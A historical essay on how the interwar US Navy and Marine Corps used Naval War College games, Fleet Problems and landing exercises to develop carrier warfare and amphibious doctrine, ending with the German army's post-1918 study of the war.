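The US Navy kept testing its ideas in two ways that were cheaper than sinking a battleship every few years to see how much aircraft had improved. At the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, officers played war games on charts and on a large floor. In most years from 1923 to 1940, the fleet also held a Fleet Problem, a large exercise in which real ships and aircraft took opposing sides. The aircraft carrier is a good case for judging both methods because the Navy had none in 1919, but its Pacific fleet depended on them by 1944.

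In *Winning a Future War* (2017), a history of the Newport games, Friedman gives the games an enormous and perhaps decisive share of the credit for this change. He and Jon Scott Logel, a professor of war gaming at the College, reviewed the evidence again in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), which followed Hoover's work to digitise College game records from about 1885 to 1945.

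### How a Newport game ran

In a war game, players command opposing forces on a map or floor under set rules, and umpires decide the results. At Newport both sides were free to play to win. In the Hoover Institution discussion, Friedman says that British officers, and he suspects Japanese ones, instead used games to run through their own plan and ask what might go wrong with it.

The staff began by giving each side a situation, including its forces, its orders from home and the usual weather. Every student wrote an "estimate of the situation", starting from what the enemy probably wanted, and turned it into orders. Players then moved their fleets across charts, while umpires told them only what their scouts could have seen. When the fleets met, play shifted to the floor and slowed to three-minute moves. Afterwards everyone went over the result in a critique.

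The 1923 rules filled 110 pages and covered communications, gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft. For gunfire, the staff measured damage in hits by 14-inch shells that pierced a ship's armour, and gave every ship a "life" of a certain number of hits. A ship with a life of 15 that took the equivalent of one such hit per move would last 15 moves, or 45 minutes.

To compare whole fleets, the staff multiplied total hitting power by total life. Both totals rise with the number of ships, so if the ships are alike, a fleet's strength rises with the square of its numbers. The treaty ratio of five American battleships to three Japanese therefore gave the Americans an advantage of 25 to 9. The Japanese could eliminate that advantage by disabling two of every five American battleships before the main battle.

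Logel says that in the 1930s the umpires could need 57 minutes to work out three minutes of gunfire. The rules left out luck. Damage built up hit by hit, so no ship could blow up suddenly, as the British battlecruiser *Hood* did in 1941, and a single bomb could put a carrier's deck out of use but could not sink the ship. Friedman finds that the staff credited every navy with equally well-trained crews. Players therefore could not count on Japanese airmen being slow-thinking, as the American intelligence handbook of 1940 described them.

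### The damaged battleships of 1933

Each year's course ended with a "big game" that lasted about a month and usually simulated some or all of War Plan Orange. In the 1933 game, Rear Admiral Ernest King, who later led the Navy in the war, commanded the American (Blue) fleet, which set out from Hawaii for the southern Philippines. The staff thought his plan would not make an interesting game, so he agreed to play another, with a route south of the Japanese-held islands.

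Captain Wilbur Van Auken, head of the Naval War College's research department, analysed the result in *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933). The Orange (Japanese) submarines lost track of King's fleet on the first night. King turned south the next day, and the Orange players could not find him for a week. When they did, they sent cruisers and destroyers against him in two massed torpedo attacks at night. He largely escaped the first by changing course.

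By the end Blue had lost more than 30 destroyers and the carrier *Ranger*. Three of its battleships had sunk or could make less than 10 knots, and twelve heavy cruisers had sunk or had serious damage. Orange had lost 14 cruisers and almost three-quarters of its destroyers. Blue was then over 3,200 miles from Pearl Harbor and heading for a harbour with no dry dock for repairing hulls below the waterline. Van Auken thought Blue would probably lose every ship with underwater damage.

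In Friedman's more dramatic account, most of the American battleships had torpedo damage and stayed afloat only while their pumps ran. They would have settled on the bottom of a Philippine anchorage, while the Japanese went home for repairs and returned as the stronger fleet. The College's president sent Van Auken's analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, which seems to have happened with no other game. By 1935 the Navy had replaced the through ticket with the step-by-step advance. In the Hoover Institution discussion, Friedman says outright that the Chief changed the plan because of the game.

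Van Auken's own memorandum supports a weaker claim. He counted three crippled battleships, although he attached separate lists of damage. The game ended at sea, with each commander believing he was the stronger. The United States had fifteen battleships in 1933, and the Japanese (Orange) fleet had nine battleships and battlecruisers. Even without the three cripples, Blue's twelve against nine would have given it an advantage of 16 to 9 under the College's square rule, before counting any damage to the Japanese ships. The Japanese ships were also about as far from their own yards as Blue's cripples were from Hawaii. Van Auken wanted a secure, fully equipped base, but he did not propose capturing islands on the way to get one, and he doubted that any American government would send such an expedition.

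The war planners had also been moving towards an advance through the islands since 1926, so the game was probably one push among several.

The 1933 game was most useful as a repeat of earlier games. Van Auken compared it with the Orange games played since 1927, in which slow supply ships had held the fleet to 11 knots or less and made it an easy target for submarines. In 1933 the staff assumed supply ships that could make 14 knots, but Blue's losses were about the same. This was close to a controlled experiment, and it showed that a small increase in speed would not save the through ticket. From 1935 every big game included the capture of an island base.

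### What only real ships could show

Umpires could assume that a carrier would launch a squadron, but they could not learn from a table how long its crew would need. The College also never managed to model air combat realistically. The Fleet Problems supplied some of the missing facts. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) describes them one by one. In the first, in February 1923, the battleship *Oklahoma* played a carrier and a single seaplane stood for a squadron. The umpires ruled that the seaplane's miniature bombs had wrecked part of a dam on the Panama Canal.

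The Navy's first real carrier, *Langley*, was a converted coal ship. Captain Joseph Reeves took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925, after serving as head of tactics at Newport. He had commanded Blue's aircraft in a game there and learned how important it was to land them quickly. A carrier can keep in the air only as many aircraft as it can recover before the last one runs out of fuel. At first the crew had to take each aircraft down to the hangar before the next could land. If that takes five minutes, the ship recovers twelve aircraft in an hour, compared with forty at ninety seconds each.

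Reeves had the crew roll each aircraft to the front of the deck as soon as it stopped. A wire barrier across the deck protected the parked aircraft from any landing aircraft that missed the arresting wires. When all had landed, the crew pushed them back to the stern to refuel and rearm them for the next launch. Within about three years *Langley* was operating more than twice as many aircraft as before. According to Friedman, this method is why three American carriers brought roughly as many aircraft to Midway as four Japanese ones.

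The Navy's next two carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, were far larger because it built them on the hulls of cancelled battlecruisers. Both took part in Fleet Problem IX in January 1929. Admiral William Pratt, commanding the attacking side, let *Saratoga* leave the main force and circle round to the south with one cruiser. Before dawn on 26 January it launched about 70 aircraft, which reached the locks of the Panama Canal almost unopposed. The umpires ruled that the aircraft had destroyed the locks, but also that the defenders had sunk *Saratoga* three times that day. Officers could conclude that a carrier was able to surprise a distant target but was very likely to sink if the enemy found it. Both conclusions broadly held in the carrier battles of 1942.

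Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, the early sceptic about a dash to Manila, made a similar attack on Hawaii in a joint exercise with the Army in 1932. He left his slower ships behind, took *Saratoga* and *Lexington* through bad weather to the north of Oahu, and launched 152 aircraft at dawn on Sunday, 7 February. They caught most of the defending aircraft on the ground at and around Pearl Harbor. The Army disputed the result, and the umpires doubted that carriers could attack Oahu against a strong air defence without serious risk. Their doubt was reasonable if the defenders were alert, but they were not alert when Yarnell attacked, nor when the Japanese attacked on a Sunday in December 1941.

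Exercises were artificial in their own ways. A Fleet Problem cost so much that its organisers had to make sure the two sides met. At Newport scouting could fail, as it did in a game soon after 1933, when the Orange players spent weeks looking for a fleet that had gone north via the Aleutian Islands. Captains at sea could not fire live weapons at each other or risk their ships in night attacks. The Japanese also listened to the fleet's radio messages and worked out parts of the American war plan from them, whereas a game at Newport could stay secret.

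### From the game floor to the next carrier

Reeves found a problem in the College's war games and solved it aboard ship, and the College then used reports from the fleet to revise its game rules. The results of the games also reached the ship designers. When the Navy was considering its next carriers, it asked the College how the ships would fight, and the College's president replied with percentages from the 1930 games. Friedman says in the Hoover Institution discussion that such answers shaped the following class, the *Yorktown* and its sisters.

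Players also saw how easily a bomb could close a flight deck. Under the early rules, a carrier with a damaged deck had to go to a shipyard and missed the rest of the campaign. The Navy therefore looked for decks that a crew could repair at sea. At Midway in June 1942, Japanese bombs holed *Yorktown*'s deck, but the crew had the ship ready to fly aircraft again in about two hours. The next group of Japanese pilots mistook it for another, undamaged carrier. Players also lost pilots very quickly, and Friedman credits the games with persuading the Navy to set up large training programmes before the war.

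Designers sometimes had to make decisions before they had the evidence. *Ranger*, the first American ship built as a carrier from the start, was small because the Navy wanted as many carriers as possible within its treaty tonnage. Officers had settled on this size before they had much experience with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. *Ranger* proved too small and too slow for the Pacific battles and spent most of the war in the Atlantic.

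The College was most influential from 1930 to 1934, partly because Pratt, one of its former presidents, was Chief of Naval Operations for most of that time. In 1934 the Navy moved it into the school system and stopped asking its advice on ship designs. Battleships dominated the building programme that the Navy proposed in 1939–40. This had some justification, because nobody had yet shown that carrier aircraft could sink a modern battleship in the open sea. According to Friedman, by the 1930s the Navy expected aircraft to replace battleships and was debating only when.

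### Carriers in Britain and Japan

The American, British and Japanese navies still expected the battleship to decide a war at sea, but they built and used their carriers differently.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of carrier aircraft | Navy | Royal Air Force until 1939 | Navy |
| Air group of a late pre-war design | About 80 (*Yorktown*) | About 36 (*Illustrious*) | About 72 (*Shōkaku*) |
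| Where the crew kept aircraft | Many on deck | In an armoured hangar | In enclosed hangars |
| Preparation for heavy losses of pilots | Large training programmes | Modest | Very little |

In a 2026 Hoover Institution essay, Friedman writes that students at the British naval college heard one lecture on carrier aviation and played one game, at the end of their course. He argues that American designers had to build better aircraft because Orange players kept meeting land-based aircraft in the Japanese islands. For much of the period, the British expected to meet only other carrier aircraft, which they assumed would also have limited performance.

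Apart from the difference in teaching, the Royal Navy spent twenty years without control of its own aircraft. Its newest carriers had small air groups partly because it deliberately gave up aircraft capacity for armour. These ships would fight close to enemy airfields in Europe and, before radar, could not rely on fighters to stop a raid. In November 1940 just 21 slow biplanes from *Illustrious* attacked Taranto at night and put three Italian battleships out of action.

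Japan complicates the view that gaming explains American success, because its officers gamed as well. By December 1941 they could send six carriers and some 350 aircraft against a single target, which no other navy could do, but they lacked staying power. Japan's two best carriers, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, missed Midway because of the Battle of the Coral Sea a month earlier. *Shōkaku* had deck damage that crews could not repair quickly, and *Zuikaku* had lost too many aircraft and aircrews. Friedman blames deck damage for both absences, but no bomb had hit *Zuikaku*. Its losses support his other argument, that the Japanese prepared for one great battle and not for the long campaign around it.

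He attributes the difference to the month-long American games. They may have helped, but Japan also had far less industry and fuel, and its leaders planned for a short war largely because they did not expect to win a long one. Germany's war gaming was thorough too. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes how every graduate of the German staff college had to learn to plan and run war games, and students played them in the border regions where the army fought in 1939–40.

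It also matters whether officers accept a bad result. In his memoirs the Japanese airman Mitsuo Fuchida describes a rehearsal for Midway in which an umpire's dice gave American bombers nine hits on Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was directing the game, reduced the number to three.

### Sims and the British gun

Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in Europe during the First World War, reopened the College in 1919 and made war games central to it. In 1922 he used the College's new method of comparing fleets to attack the Washington Treaty. The treaty was supposed to give the United States equality with Britain, but he calculated that the British battle fleet was still superior.

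The result depended on a false figure for the British 15-inch gun, which armed 13 ships. Sims's staff gave it such a high muzzle velocity that it outperformed the best American 16-inch gun. With a realistic velocity, it ranked between the American 16-inch and 14-inch guns, and the British fleet came out weaker. In his book, Friedman treats this as a data error, but in the Hoover Institution discussion he says that Sims cheated.

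The College repeated its finding in 1924, while the Navy was arguing with Britain over whether the treaty allowed American guns to be elevated further to increase their range. In 1930, after a new treaty that Pratt had helped to negotiate, the College decided that the American fleet was clearly superior. Some of the data were still wrong, and Reeves criticised the report harshly. In 1937 an officer of the Bureau of Ordnance objected to the whole procedure, because the Navy did not know how thick foreign deck armour was or how foreign shells behaved on impact.

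These mistakes did little harm in battle, since the United States never fought the kind of gunnery duel they concerned. Friedman finds that the calculations even helped, by encouraging officers to fight at ranges beyond 20,000 yards. At those ranges officers needed aircraft to see where their shells fell, so they began to think about controlling the air above the fleet.

### Night battle, submarines and torpedoes

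Night fighting was a much more damaging failure. The Orange players of 1933 attacked with torpedoes in the dark, much as the Japanese navy did nine years later, so the College had identified the threat. Van Auken warned that crews would find it very hard to tell friend from foe in such a battle, and that perhaps no rules could cover what might happen. The fleet could have studied these battles at sea, but according to Friedman it generally did not exercise at night for fear of fatal accidents. The British and Japanese navies accepted that risk. In August 1942 a Japanese squadron surprised Allied ships at night near Savo Island, off Guadalcanal, and sank four heavy cruisers.

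Better equipment alone did not solve the problem. At Tassafaronga that November, the Americans had radar, but the Japanese still sank one of their cruisers and damaged three others. According to a U.S. Navy summary of Russell Crenshaw's book on the battle, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet commander, first responded by asking for more training. Crenshaw, who had been a gunnery officer at the battle, later found deeper causes, including faulty American torpedoes, overconfidence and poor intelligence about the Japanese. The Bureau of Ordnance had refused to believe in Japan's long-range torpedo.

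Exercises taught submarine captains to be too cautious. Umpires tended to count a submarine as lost once aircraft or destroyers had detected it, and senior officers criticised captains whose periscopes gave them away. Captains learned to stay deep by day and to aim by underwater sound instead of using the periscope. This method hardly ever worked in the war, and sinking ships required much bolder attacks, often on the surface at night. The Navy replaced about three in ten of its submarine captains in 1942, many of them for poor results.

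The College almost entirely missed the submarines' most important task, attacking Japanese merchant shipping. It never played a large campaign of this kind, because players expected Britain to be neutral and feared sinking British ships. Friedman mentions in the Hoover Institution discussion that a couple of smaller games did include such attacks. Their results suggested that a submarine would not last long unless its captain could sink ships on sight. The Navy ordered its submarines to do this within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, though they had not practised it.

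Its submarines also had a torpedo that often failed. The Navy had developed a secret magnetic exploder to set off the warhead as the torpedo passed beneath a ship, where the hull has least protection. Torpedoes were expensive, and Friedman says the Navy tested the exploder only once, with a misleading result. Crews practiced with dummy heads that were lighter than real warheads, so nobody noticed that, with a real warhead, the torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its setting. The magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all. The torpedo also had an ordinary contact exploder, but a square hit could crush its firing pin before it set off the charge.

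Each fault made the next harder to detect. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker with its first hits, then fired one torpedo after another at it from a nearly perfect position. Most struck the side and did not explode. The Navy did not have a torpedo that its captains could trust until that autumn, almost two years into the war. The station responsible for these weapons was on an island in Newport harbour, a short boat ride from the College, where torpedoes in the games always behaved as the rules assumed. A few dozen live shots at old hulls in the 1930s would probably have exposed all three faults.

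### Nimitz's remark

In a lecture at the College in 1960, Nimitz said officers had played out the war with Japan there so often "that nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The best-known version of the remark makes an exception for the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who crashed their aircraft into ships from 1944. Logel says this version dates only from 1962, when the College corresponded with the retired admiral about the wording.

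| Feature of the Pacific war | In the games or exercises? | State of the fleet in December 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier raid on Hawaii | Yes, in 1932 | Surprised |
| Massed torpedo attacks at night | Yes | Little realistic practice |
| Capture of island bases | Yes, regularly from 1935 | Training under way |
| Heavy losses of pilots | Yes | Training programmes in place |
| Submarine war on Japanese trade | Only on a small scale | Suitable submarines, bad torpedoes |
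| Fighters guided by radar | No | Just beginning |
| Collapse of the European colonies in Asia | No | No plan to face it alone |
| Fight to unconditional surrender | No | No plan |
| Kamikazes | No | No defence prepared |

Nimitz was right about more than half of this list, in the sense that someone had played out the event in a game. But hundreds of officers played so many games over two decades that almost any event would resemble something in the records. A forecast is useful only if people can tell beforehand which of the many possibilities to prepare for. The records included both the raid on Hawaii and the night torpedo attacks, yet the fleet was unready for either.

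In a Hoover Institution essay, Logel argues that the games succeeded by giving officers "habits of mind" for making decisions with new weapons and too little information; he does not defend them as forecasts. Another Hoover Institution essay calls the story built on Nimitz's remark a myth and says the games' influence came mainly through the students who played them. Friedman agrees that the games trained officers, but he also regards the College as a laboratory whose findings changed ships and plans.

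The evidence for Friedman's view of the College as a laboratory is good for carriers, where the Navy asked questions and the College answered with results from its games. The evidence is weaker for war plans because, as Friedman acknowledges, the correspondence between the College and the war planners has not survived, so nobody can say exactly how the planners used the games.

Logel's explanation is plausible but hard to test. All but one of the admirals who commanded fighting forces in the 1941 fleet had attended the College, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. The graduates included both Nimitz and Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet the Japanese surprised at Pearl Harbor.

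Nimitz had made a more modest claim on 2 December 1941, five days before that attack. He told the graduating class that the course had strengthened their reasoning, so that they could work apart and still reach decisions that served a common plan. The best example is Raymond Spruance, a cruiser officer who had studied and taught at Newport. He took over two carriers shortly before Midway, when their usual commander, William Halsey, fell ill. Spruance used them well in his first carrier battle, although he had Halsey's experienced air staff to advise him.

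## Writing a doctrine for landings under fire

The step-by-step advance in War Plan Orange depended on landings under fire, which many officers thought hopeless. The fleet needed anchorages and airfields in the Marshall and Caroline Islands, and Japan was likely to defend them. An attacker can look for an empty beach on a long coast, but many atoll islets are so small that the defenders can cover every shore. Troops would have to land from boats against machine guns and artillery.

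In the most recent large attempt, Allied troops landed on the Gallipoli peninsula in Turkey in April 1915, but by January 1916 they had given up and left. Hemler's *Getting the Shells to Fall Where You Want Them* (2020) describes units coming ashore on the wrong beaches, commanders hesitating, and ships and artillery giving too little support. Roger Keyes, chief of staff of the British squadron there, concluded that it was folly to storm a defended beach in daylight. In 1920 the American general William Haan reasoned that an enemy force landing from boats would be mostly infantry, with little ammunition and only the smallest guns.

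### Ellis's study of Micronesia

In 1921 Major Earl Ellis, a US Marine Corps staff officer, wrote a secret 30,000-word study of how to take Japanese-held islands in the Pacific. Major General John Lejeune, the Commandant of the Corps, approved it that July. In the text reproduced by the Habele Institute, Ellis divided the campaign into three phases, beginning with the Marshall Islands. He wanted nine regiments of 2,000 men each for that first phase.

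He advised that transports approach in the dark and land their troops at daybreak. Warships should stand off to the sides so that they could keep firing until the boats were close to the beach. Each transport should carry a complete unit with all its weapons, because nobody could reorganise a force at sea. Once ashore, the men should push inland immediately, since the landing would "entirely succeed or fail practically on the beach". He thought boats could cross the coral reefs in good weather but would more often have to use the gaps in them.

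Ellis's advice on how to land held up better than his choice of where to land. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Pete Ellis Amphibious Warfare Prophet* (1977) calls his study one of the most amazingly prophetic documents in military history. A short biography in the Marine Corps reprint, *Advanced Base Operations in Micronesia* (Ellis, 1992), claims that the real campaign departed from his plan only where technology had changed. This is too generous. Ellis assigned five of his nine regiments to the atolls of Eniwetok, Wotje and Jaluit, and expected to occupy others, including Kwajalein, with little fighting. In 1944 Kwajalein was a major Japanese base. The Americans attacked it with two reinforced divisions, each about as large as Ellis's whole force, and bypassed Wotje and Jaluit.

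Ellis was posing as a civilian to scout the Palau Islands when he died there in May 1923. The likely cause was drink, though there were rumours that the Japanese were responsible.

### From Culebra to Quantico

The Marines practiced landings on the Caribbean island of Culebra in early 1924. They had too few men and unsuitable boats, the naval bombardment was superficial, and crews had stowed the supplies badly aboard the only transport. The exercises stopped after 1925 because the Corps had sent its men to Nicaragua and China and to guard the US mail. But in 1927 the Joint Board assigned the Marines to seize and defend advanced bases for the fleet. In December 1933, with the troops home from Nicaragua, the Navy created the Fleet Marine Force, a permanent landing force that numbered about 3,000 the following summer.

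Officers at the Marine Corps Schools in Quantico, Virginia, had meanwhile begun to study Gallipoli in detail. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Progress and Purpose*, every student in 1932–33 received a copy of the British official history. The British admiral L. E. H. Maund later attributed the failure to poor technique and equipment and a lack of belief in amphibious warfare. A force could correct all of these faults, and the Marines worked on much the same assumption.

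In November 1933 the Schools suspended classes so that staff and students could write the *Tentative Manual for Landing Operations*. Each person listed, in order, everything that had to happen in a landing. Two committees merged the lists into an outline, about 70 officers discussed it in January 1934, and the last chapters were ready by June. After several revisions, the Navy adopted the text in August 1938 as its own *Landing Operations Doctrine* (U.S. Navy, 1938) and ordered all copies of the 1935 edition burned. The Army issued the Navy's text as its own manual in 1941.

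General James Breckinridge, who ran the Schools, admitted that the writers had been largely "groping in the dark". From 1935 to 1941 the Navy and Marines tested the writers' work every winter in the Fleet Landing Exercises, on Culebra and nearby Vieques or on San Clemente, off California. A much larger exercise followed at New River, North Carolina, in the summer of 1941.

### What the manual taught and the exercises revealed

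The manual put a naval officer in charge of the whole attack. The commander of the landing force and the commanders of the ships providing gunfire and transport served under that officer as equals. This arrangement suited the first hours, when troops in boats could do nothing for themselves, but its writers did not foresee a dispute over who should run the battle once the troops were established ashore. According to *Evolution of Modern Amphibious Warfare, 1920-1941*, a chapter of the Marines' official history, the exercises did not lead to a correction either, and the first important change came towards the end of the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942–43.

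Until the troops could land artillery, they depended on ships' guns designed to sink other ships. The guns fired on a flat path, so a small error could drop a shell among the boats, and their armour-piercing shells buried themselves in the sand before exploding.

Timing the ships' fire was harder still. In October 1931 Major Charles Barrett, who later wrote much of the manual, worked through the problem in a letter to a naval officer. If machine guns opened fire on boats 1,500 yards from shore and moving at eight knots, the boats would take about five and a half minutes to reach the beach. The ships could shell the beach for two or three of those minutes at most, so the boats would have no help for roughly half the run. Barrett added that an alert enemy would probably hold its fire until the men started climbing out, when the ships could not help them.

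The writers answered this problem with a fixed timetable of fire and accepted a long gap before the first troops landed. Hemler counts 28 pages on the naval supporting groups and less than one on coordinating their gunfire. Gunners learned in the exercises which shells suited which targets, but umpires often banned firing while troops were ashore, or had the ships shell a different island, so the two services never practised the most dangerous part. A 1938 report proposed that the troops call for fire themselves. Zabecki's *Naval Gunfire Shore Support* lists other needs that the exercises exposed, including a shell made for land targets and longer, more concentrated fire.

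Naval officers feared submarines and aircraft, so they also wanted to fire from long range while moving fast, and to leave early. They therefore entered the war planning a short bombardment that would stun the defenders without destroying their positions.

**Air support.** The 1934 manual called for three aircraft for every enemy aircraft, and the 1938 edition called for four. They were to win control of the air, guide the boats, direct the ships' guns and attack the beach until the artillery landed. Marine pilots in Nicaragua had flown slow, open-cockpit aircraft and could throttle back to listen for machine-gun fire. In the faster, enclosed aircraft of 1940, pilots could hardly tell hills held by their own side from those held by the enemy. According to the critique of that winter's exercise on Culebra, one air group was at one stage "impartial in their attack". The Marines wanted observers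 with radios in the front line, but the first standard instructions for them did not appear until September 1942, a month after the landing on Guadalcanal.

**From ship to shore.** The planners treated the boat trip as part of the attack, with its own formations and timing. Each transport carrying combat troops would bring enough boats for a reinforced battalion, so losing one ship would not cripple the landing. The men climbed down nets into the boats, and a control vessel led each group to a marked starting point, the line of departure, where the boats lined up. Guide boats and an aircraft helped each group find the right beach. This system changed little during the exercises, and the Marines used it at Guadalcanal, although the boats themselves were its weak point.

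The manual explained how the first troops ashore should set up communications with the ships and hold the beachhead until their own artillery arrived. The exercises could not test this properly, because flags stood in for enemy units and there were too few Marines. An admiral who watched the 1936 exercise judged the Fleet Marine Force totally inadequate against determined opposition. In 1939 it had 3,422 enlisted men, less than a fifth of the force Ellis had wanted for the Marshalls.

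The manual required "combat loading", which meant packing a ship so that the things the troops would need first came off first, even if this wasted space that a merchant crew would have filled. The exercises supported the principle, though the Marines rarely had suitable transports to practise it on.

The arrangements for handling supplies on the beach did much worse. A naval beach party and a separate Marine shore party shared the work, and the labourers came from the troops held in reserve. Until 1941 the exercises landed too few supplies to show the weakness. One Marine recalled that the shore party for a brigade in January 1941 was an elderly major and two small piles of ammunition boxes. General Holland Smith reported that the supplies that could be landed at New River, apart from food, would have lasted no more than three days. He proposed a single shore party under the landing force's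 command, with its own labourers. The Marines added a battalion for this work in January 1942, and the Navy published the new rules on 1 August, six days before the Guadalcanal landing. The battalion had no chance to practise on a large scale, and the shortage of trained labour on the beach nearly had serious consequences.

### Boats and tractors

The Marines had a doctrine before they had boats suited to it. In the 1930s they tried the Navy's boats, which handled badly in surf, and several modified fishing boats, whose bows were so high that men had to drop ten feet to the beach.

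Andrew Higgins, a boat builder in New Orleans, already had a better design. His 1926 Eureka boat was meant for trappers and oil drillers working in the shallow waters of the lower Mississippi. It had a tunnel to protect the propeller and a bow that could slide up a bank and back off again. Higgins brought it to Quantico in 1934, but the Navy had no money for it. The Navy tested one in 1938, and the Eureka outperformed the Navy's own boats in the 1939 landing exercise. In 1940 the Navy adopted a 36-foot version as standard.

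Men still had to climb over the sides of Higgins's Eureka boat. In April 1941 an officer at Quantico showed Higgins a photograph of a Japanese landing boat with a ramp in the bow. Lieutenant Victor Krulak had sent the photograph from Shanghai in 1937, but the Marines took nearly four years to act on his report. Higgins built a similar ramp into a Eureka at his own expense, and it passed its official trials in June, about two months after he saw the photograph. It became the LCVP, the Higgins boat of the war.

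The amphibian tractor also had civilian origins. Donald Roebling designed the tracked vehicle in Florida to swim and crawl over land in the Everglades. The Marines learned of it from a magazine article in 1937, and the first military models, called LVTs, arrived in 1941. The Marines used them mainly to carry supplies. In the 1930s they had imagined amphibious vehicles as swimming tanks that would support the infantry with gunfire, and the manual contained no plan for sending waves of troops across a reef in them.

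### Tarawa, November 1943

The Marines met little resistance on the beach at Guadalcanal. The first large test against a strongly fortified shore came at Betio, an islet in Tarawa Atoll in the Gilbert Islands, where the Japanese had built an airfield. About 4,800 men, including construction workers, defended the islet, which was barely two miles long. Vice Admiral Raymond Spruance commanded the operation, and about 18,000 men of the 2d Marine Division took part in the assault.

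A reef blocked the way to the beaches. Walker writes that pilots who knew the islands predicted five feet of water over it at high tide, while a loaded Higgins boat needed about four. Major Frank Holland, a New Zealander who had sailed there for fifteen years, warned that the tide often fell short in November and begged for a delay. The division had 125 tractors in case the boats could not cross the reef. With about twenty men in each, they could carry some 2,500 at a time, enough for the first waves but not for the rest.

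On 20 November the transports anchored in the wrong place, blocked some of the warships' fire and had to move. The warships fired roughly 3,000 tons of shells in a few hours, but most stopped firing while the tractors were still heading in. The tractors made only about four knots, half the speed in Barrett's calculation, so the defenders had more time to recover. The tractors crossed the reef, but the tide stayed low and the boats behind them could not cross, so hundreds of men had to wade several hundred yards under fire.

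The Marines took the island in 76 hours, and nearly all the defenders died. Alexander's *Across the Reef* puts the Marines' losses at 1,115 dead or missing, including Navy medical personnel, and 2,292 wounded, or 19 per cent of the force. Only 35 of the 125 tractors were left.

The historians Jeter Isely and Philip Crowl concluded that the battle had proved the doctrine valid. It showed that troops could storm a fortified island from the sea when their own side controlled the sea and air around it, which many officers had doubted since Gallipoli. The manual's emphasis on organised waves and naval fire in place of artillery was also sound, and the Marines praised the destroyers that fired from inside the lagoon. But participants agreed that the tractors had made the difference between victory and defeat, and using them as assault craft alongside boats was an improvisation.

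The table lists the main faults that Alexander describes and the remedies that followed or that officers requested.

| Part of the doctrine | Fault at Betio | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Firing the flagship's guns knocked out its radios | Special command ships |
| Naval gunfire | Short, hasty fire over a wide area | Longer, aimed fire from closer range |
| Air support | Pilots poorly prepared for such a target | Closer coordination with ships and artillery |
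| Ship to shore | Too few tractors, with thin armour | At least 300 better tractors per division |
| Beachhead | Radios failed when wet | Waterproof radios |
| Supply | The naval commander set the order of unloading | The commander ashore would decide |

The Americans made several of these changes before they attacked Kwajalein ten weeks later. They had a team of underwater swimmers ready to survey the approaches, an idea Ellis had raised in the 1920s. Troops first put artillery on neighbouring islets. Rear Admiral Richard Conolly brought old battleships to within 2,000 yards of the shore to hit concrete defences with aimed fire (U.S. Naval Institute, *Marshalls*, 1954). Fewer than 400 Americans died taking the atoll, although its garrison was larger than Betio's. The gunners could have learned much of what they learned at Tarawa in peacetime exercises, if umpires had let ships fire live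 shells at concrete bunkers and had the damage inspected.

### Britain, Japan and the Marines' need for a mission

British officers had more direct experience of Gallipoli but did less with it. Clifford's *Amphibious Warfare Development in Britain* describes yearly paper exercises at the staff colleges. Britain waited until 1938 to set up a small centre, under Maund, to develop landing methods and craft, and still had very few landing craft when war broke out.

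Japan was ahead of both countries in equipment. By 1937 its army had ramped boats and a ship built to carry and launch them. Ellis had noted in 1921 that the Japanese had long experience of landings and had always done them well. But they preferred to land at night where the defence was weak. This worked in Malaya and the Philippines but was much harder on a small island. At Wake Island on 11 December 1941, American coastal guns drove off the first Japanese landing force before it reached the beach. The Japanese took the island on their second attempt twelve days later.

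Unlike the United States, neither country had a service whose future depended on landings. The US Marine Corps had fought in France as ordinary infantry, which left it unclear why the country needed a second army. In the early 1930s the Navy's General Board spent a year examining how large the Corps should be, while budget cuts reduced its enlisted strength from 18,000 to 15,343. Soneson (2024) credits Ellis with helping the Marines focus on a necessary mission while Congress was sceptical about paying for them, and stresses that the General Board and his own superiors pushed him towards it.

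The Marines' need for a mission explains why they persisted with landings better than it explains why they chose them. They could have specialised in the small wars they were already fighting in the Caribbean, and the board that began work on a landing text in 1931 also had orders to write one on small wars. War Plan Orange gave them a reason to put landings first, because the fleet could not cross the Pacific without bases.

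Their interest in the mission also gave them a reason to sound confident. In 1931 Barrett sat on a board that studied naval gunfire and reported that, with proper boats and trained crews, the advance over water offered "no particular disadvantage in itself". In his private letter that October, he called it "absolutely impossible" to bring in new artillery fire while troops were still advancing. The 1934 manual included his timetable for the guns but left out most of his doubts.

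## Learning from the last war: tanks and the Maginot Line

The Marines at Quantico built their doctrine by studying one failed campaign. The larger armies had four years of fighting in France and Belgium to study, and drew different lessons from it. According to 1914-1918-online's *Military Lessons of the First World War*, most soldiers accepted the value of poison gas but disagreed widely about the other new weapons. They disagreed about the tank, for example, even though Britain, France, Germany and the United States had all used it by 1918 and had much the same evidence about what it could do.

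Murray counts only two major efforts to study the war, one by the German army and one by General Pershing's headquarters in France. Skinner, in *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, calls the German study the only thorough and systematic one.

### From 57 committees to three panzer divisions

Hans von Seeckt set up 57 committees to study the war while he was also reducing the officer corps from nearly 20,000 to the 4,000 that the peace treaty allowed. He wanted the work done quickly, while memories were fresh and experienced officers still held leading posts. He asked for short studies that answered four questions:

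1. What situations arose in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
2. How well did pre-war ideas work in those situations?
3. What new guidelines came out of the use of new weapons?
4. Which new problems still had no solution?

For the fourth question, officers had to write down what they did not know. Their main unsolved problem was how to keep an attack moving after a breakthrough. In March 1918 German assault troops had broken through the British front but stopped after outrunning their guns and supplies.

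All four questions were about how to fight, and the officers who answered them did not ask whether Germany could win another war against several great powers. Gross (2011) argues in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army* that they blocked out the main reason for their defeat: Germany had fewer men and resources than its enemies. They decided that the army's methods had been right and blamed the people who had applied them.

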